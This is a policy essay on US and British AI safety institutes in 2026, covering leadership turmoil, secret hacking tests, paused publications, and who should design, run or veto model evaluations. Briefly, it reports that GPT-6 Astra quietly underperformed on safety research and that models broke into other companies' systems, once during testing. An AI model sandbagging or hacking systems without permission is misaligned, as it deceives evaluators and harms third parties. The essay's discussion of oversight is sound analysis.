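CAISI had three leaders in a few months, counting an acting director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director, and Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department announced the new testing agreements, then deleted the part of its website that described them, without explanation.

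On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating voluntary tests of models' hacking ability. A week later the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

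Senator Budd then wrote to two White House officials, asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His letter relied on the *Journal*'s report, so it isn't independent confirmation. But the Associated Press reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, which makes the June report much more credible.

It was also unclear who was in charge. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, yet Amazon's concerns about safety at Anthropic went to him. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reports that the head of the national standards agency took over from Fall as acting director while keeping his existing job. It adds that the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a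 new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's assessment, by contrast, was that the White House had made CAISI's work more important.

The US government's AI safety tests were ready by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. A White House official gave no details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The government invites companies to take part but does not require it (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

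Some of the secrecy is sensible. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers might learn which methods work. But without revealing the questions, it could still publish the rules on which models are tested, how long the tests last and what happens after a bad result.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the order. National security agencies set a secret standard for hacking ability, and a model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the first "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive the model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the federation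 objects that no outsider can catch a mistake.

It suggests having federally funded research centres check the government's evaluation standards, just as one such centre will run the new national panel on dangerous pathogen research. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and many of the relevant ones already have the secure buildings and staff they would need. But they rely on funding from government departments, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

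### Who gets to test first

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told *Politico* that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Kelly (2026) summarises the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* and adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. Neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation.

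The US may have a good reason to go first. If a model can find unknown flaws in American software, the government will want to repair them before anyone else, even an ally, learns about them. But whoever goes second can easily end up with no time to test before release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its first partners 35 days after finishing it, and American testers use their full 30 days. AISI then has five days to test, or none if the developer allows only 30 days in total.

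AISI could still test the model after release, but some of the benefit would be lost. The public would already have the model, and AISI would need the developer's help to switch off the safeguards, as it did for Astra.

British testing before release continued after the request. AISI's December results include the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November. But the September dispute shows that AISI's access depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies. Hospital boards do not have this problem, because researchers who want to study a hospital's patients must submit the study to its board.

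### What has happened since

The US institute changed its name again in the autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump decided to rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence". Asked about guardrails in late September, he told a reporter that there should be "tremendous self-regulation", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

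In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked officials at the institute to report informally to a White House office, even though the institute is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Another version of the story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), describes the institute as "tiny" and without a permanent leader. By then the pause on publishing had lasted five months, including three after the government finished designing its hacking tests.

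The institute is still working. In October, through a partnership with the institute, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test as a way to help government agencies judge models. But in early December there was still no sign of a federal requirement for developers to submit their models to any test.

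### What governments know and what they want

Access to classified knowledge is the best reason for having a government institute. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know what works, and governments don't share that with private companies. AISI also works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and with defence scientists, who know how hostile states attack computers.

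A shared institute also gets practice at reviewing. AISI has examined models at several times the rate of the American panel on dangerous pathogens, which reviewed four projects in seven years. AISI's staff can notice when a problem in one company's model also appears in another's, and they can run the same test on both. Three companies that each apply a different threshold can't make that comparison.

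Government institutes have an advantage over a developer's own reviewers because they don't lose money when the company delays a launch. But the governments that run them have other interests in AI. When the Trump administration renamed the US institute CAISI in 2025, the Commerce Secretary said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. A body with both jobs may hesitate to publish a finding that hurts an American company. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the institute for its research on security flaws in Chinese models. That research may be excellent, but an American institute takes little political risk in publishing such findings.

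The NSA has a different conflict of interest, because part of its job is to break into foreign computers. If a test reveals a new way to do this, the agency may prefer to keep it secret. Its tests may still be good, since few organisations understand hacking better, but the conflict is a reason for someone else to see the results.

The objection about political control became stronger in 2026. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory views on regulation and openness to outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. The administration removed a director and, by all accounts, stopped the institute's public reports. A company can revoke an embedded assessor's access, but the assessor can usually still go to the press. A civil servant who does that may lose their job or, if the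 results are classified, go to prison.

Britain's AISI has the same weak legal basis as CAISI, yet it kept publishing unflattering findings about American models throughout the autumn. An institute can therefore remain outspoken without a statute, though the lack of one makes it easier to silence.

More money could partly solve the institutes' staffing problem. Governments hire slowly and usually pay much less than AI companies. An institute that loses its few experts on biological weapons may have to stop testing AI for that risk, and a developer may then have the only people who can do it.

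Relying on one institute would also make its mistakes more harmful. If the NSA's secret standard omits a method of attack, the omission will affect every American model, and no other tester will know to check for it. That is a good argument for letting AISI test American models as well, although a second institute helps less if both find the same things difficult.

Tests can also go wrong. One of the recent incidents in which a model attacked systems without permission happened during AISI's testing. An institute that handles the most dangerous models with their safeguards off needs security at least as good as a developer's, and each additional institute is another place where an accident or theft could happen.

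### Which tests governments should run

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine auditing systems in other industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the tests most critical to safety, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could do the tests that only require sending a model questions and reading its answers. They could also check companies' management and security, as auditors already do in other industries.

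The reasoning is that public bodies are most useful where the danger is great, the information is sensitive and a company's claims are expensive to check. Stein and colleagues thought a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees for this work, as it does for nuclear safety. The American institute has far fewer.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers who should design the tests, separately from who should run them. The four options are a government team, a government working with contractors, outside groups with grants, and the AI companies themselves. The paper uses nine criteria to assess first who is capable of designing a test and then who is suitable.

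Who should design a test of an AI model depends on the type of risk. Only a government has the classified knowledge to test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, so almost no one else could design that test. The company may be the most capable designer of a test of whether its model tampers with its own training, but it has a conflict of interest. An outside group with a grant might then be the best choice, if the company gave it enough access. A test of whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice needs medical expertise more than intelligence expertise. Companies and governments can also work together, as when a private company made the DualChem test in partnership with a government institute.

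Separating test design from use also helps if a government stops its own institute from publishing. Other people can still run a test that an outside group has already released, but they can't run the NSA's tests.

A related proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would create a body to accredit and fund evaluators. The federation complains that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors that companies have chosen. AISI's work is an exception, but even AISI can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. A clearinghouse could pay evaluators so that they don't depend on developers for money, but they would still depend on developers for access unless a law required it.

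### Whether an institute should be able to stop a release

Scholefield and colleagues go much further, proposing a treaty that would require audits of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. An international network of institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network would be something like a single review board for AI, with the power to refuse approval.

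Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI as saying that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. They also cite an argument by the researcher Righetti that failing a test of dangerous ability is more informative than passing one. A model that can't answer basic questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but one that answers them all may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

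When a model fails a test of dangerous ability, that is now weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. The test only shows this if the model does its best, but GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without admitting it, so a model that fails might be hiding what it can do.

Righetti suggests working backwards from the evidence that would convince a policymaker to halt development, such as a randomised trial of whether novices with a model's help could make a biological weapon. The trial would use a harmless substitute for the weapon. It would take months, so it might be better suited to decisions about a whole generation of models than about a single release.

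Miotti and Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues also review, would make developers provide positive evidence that a model is safe. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is, because a borderline model would be released if the institute had to prove danger but held back if the developer had to prove safety. The requirement also discourages secrecy, because a company that gives testers little access weakens its own case. If the institute had to prove danger, limiting access would improve the company's chances of a release.
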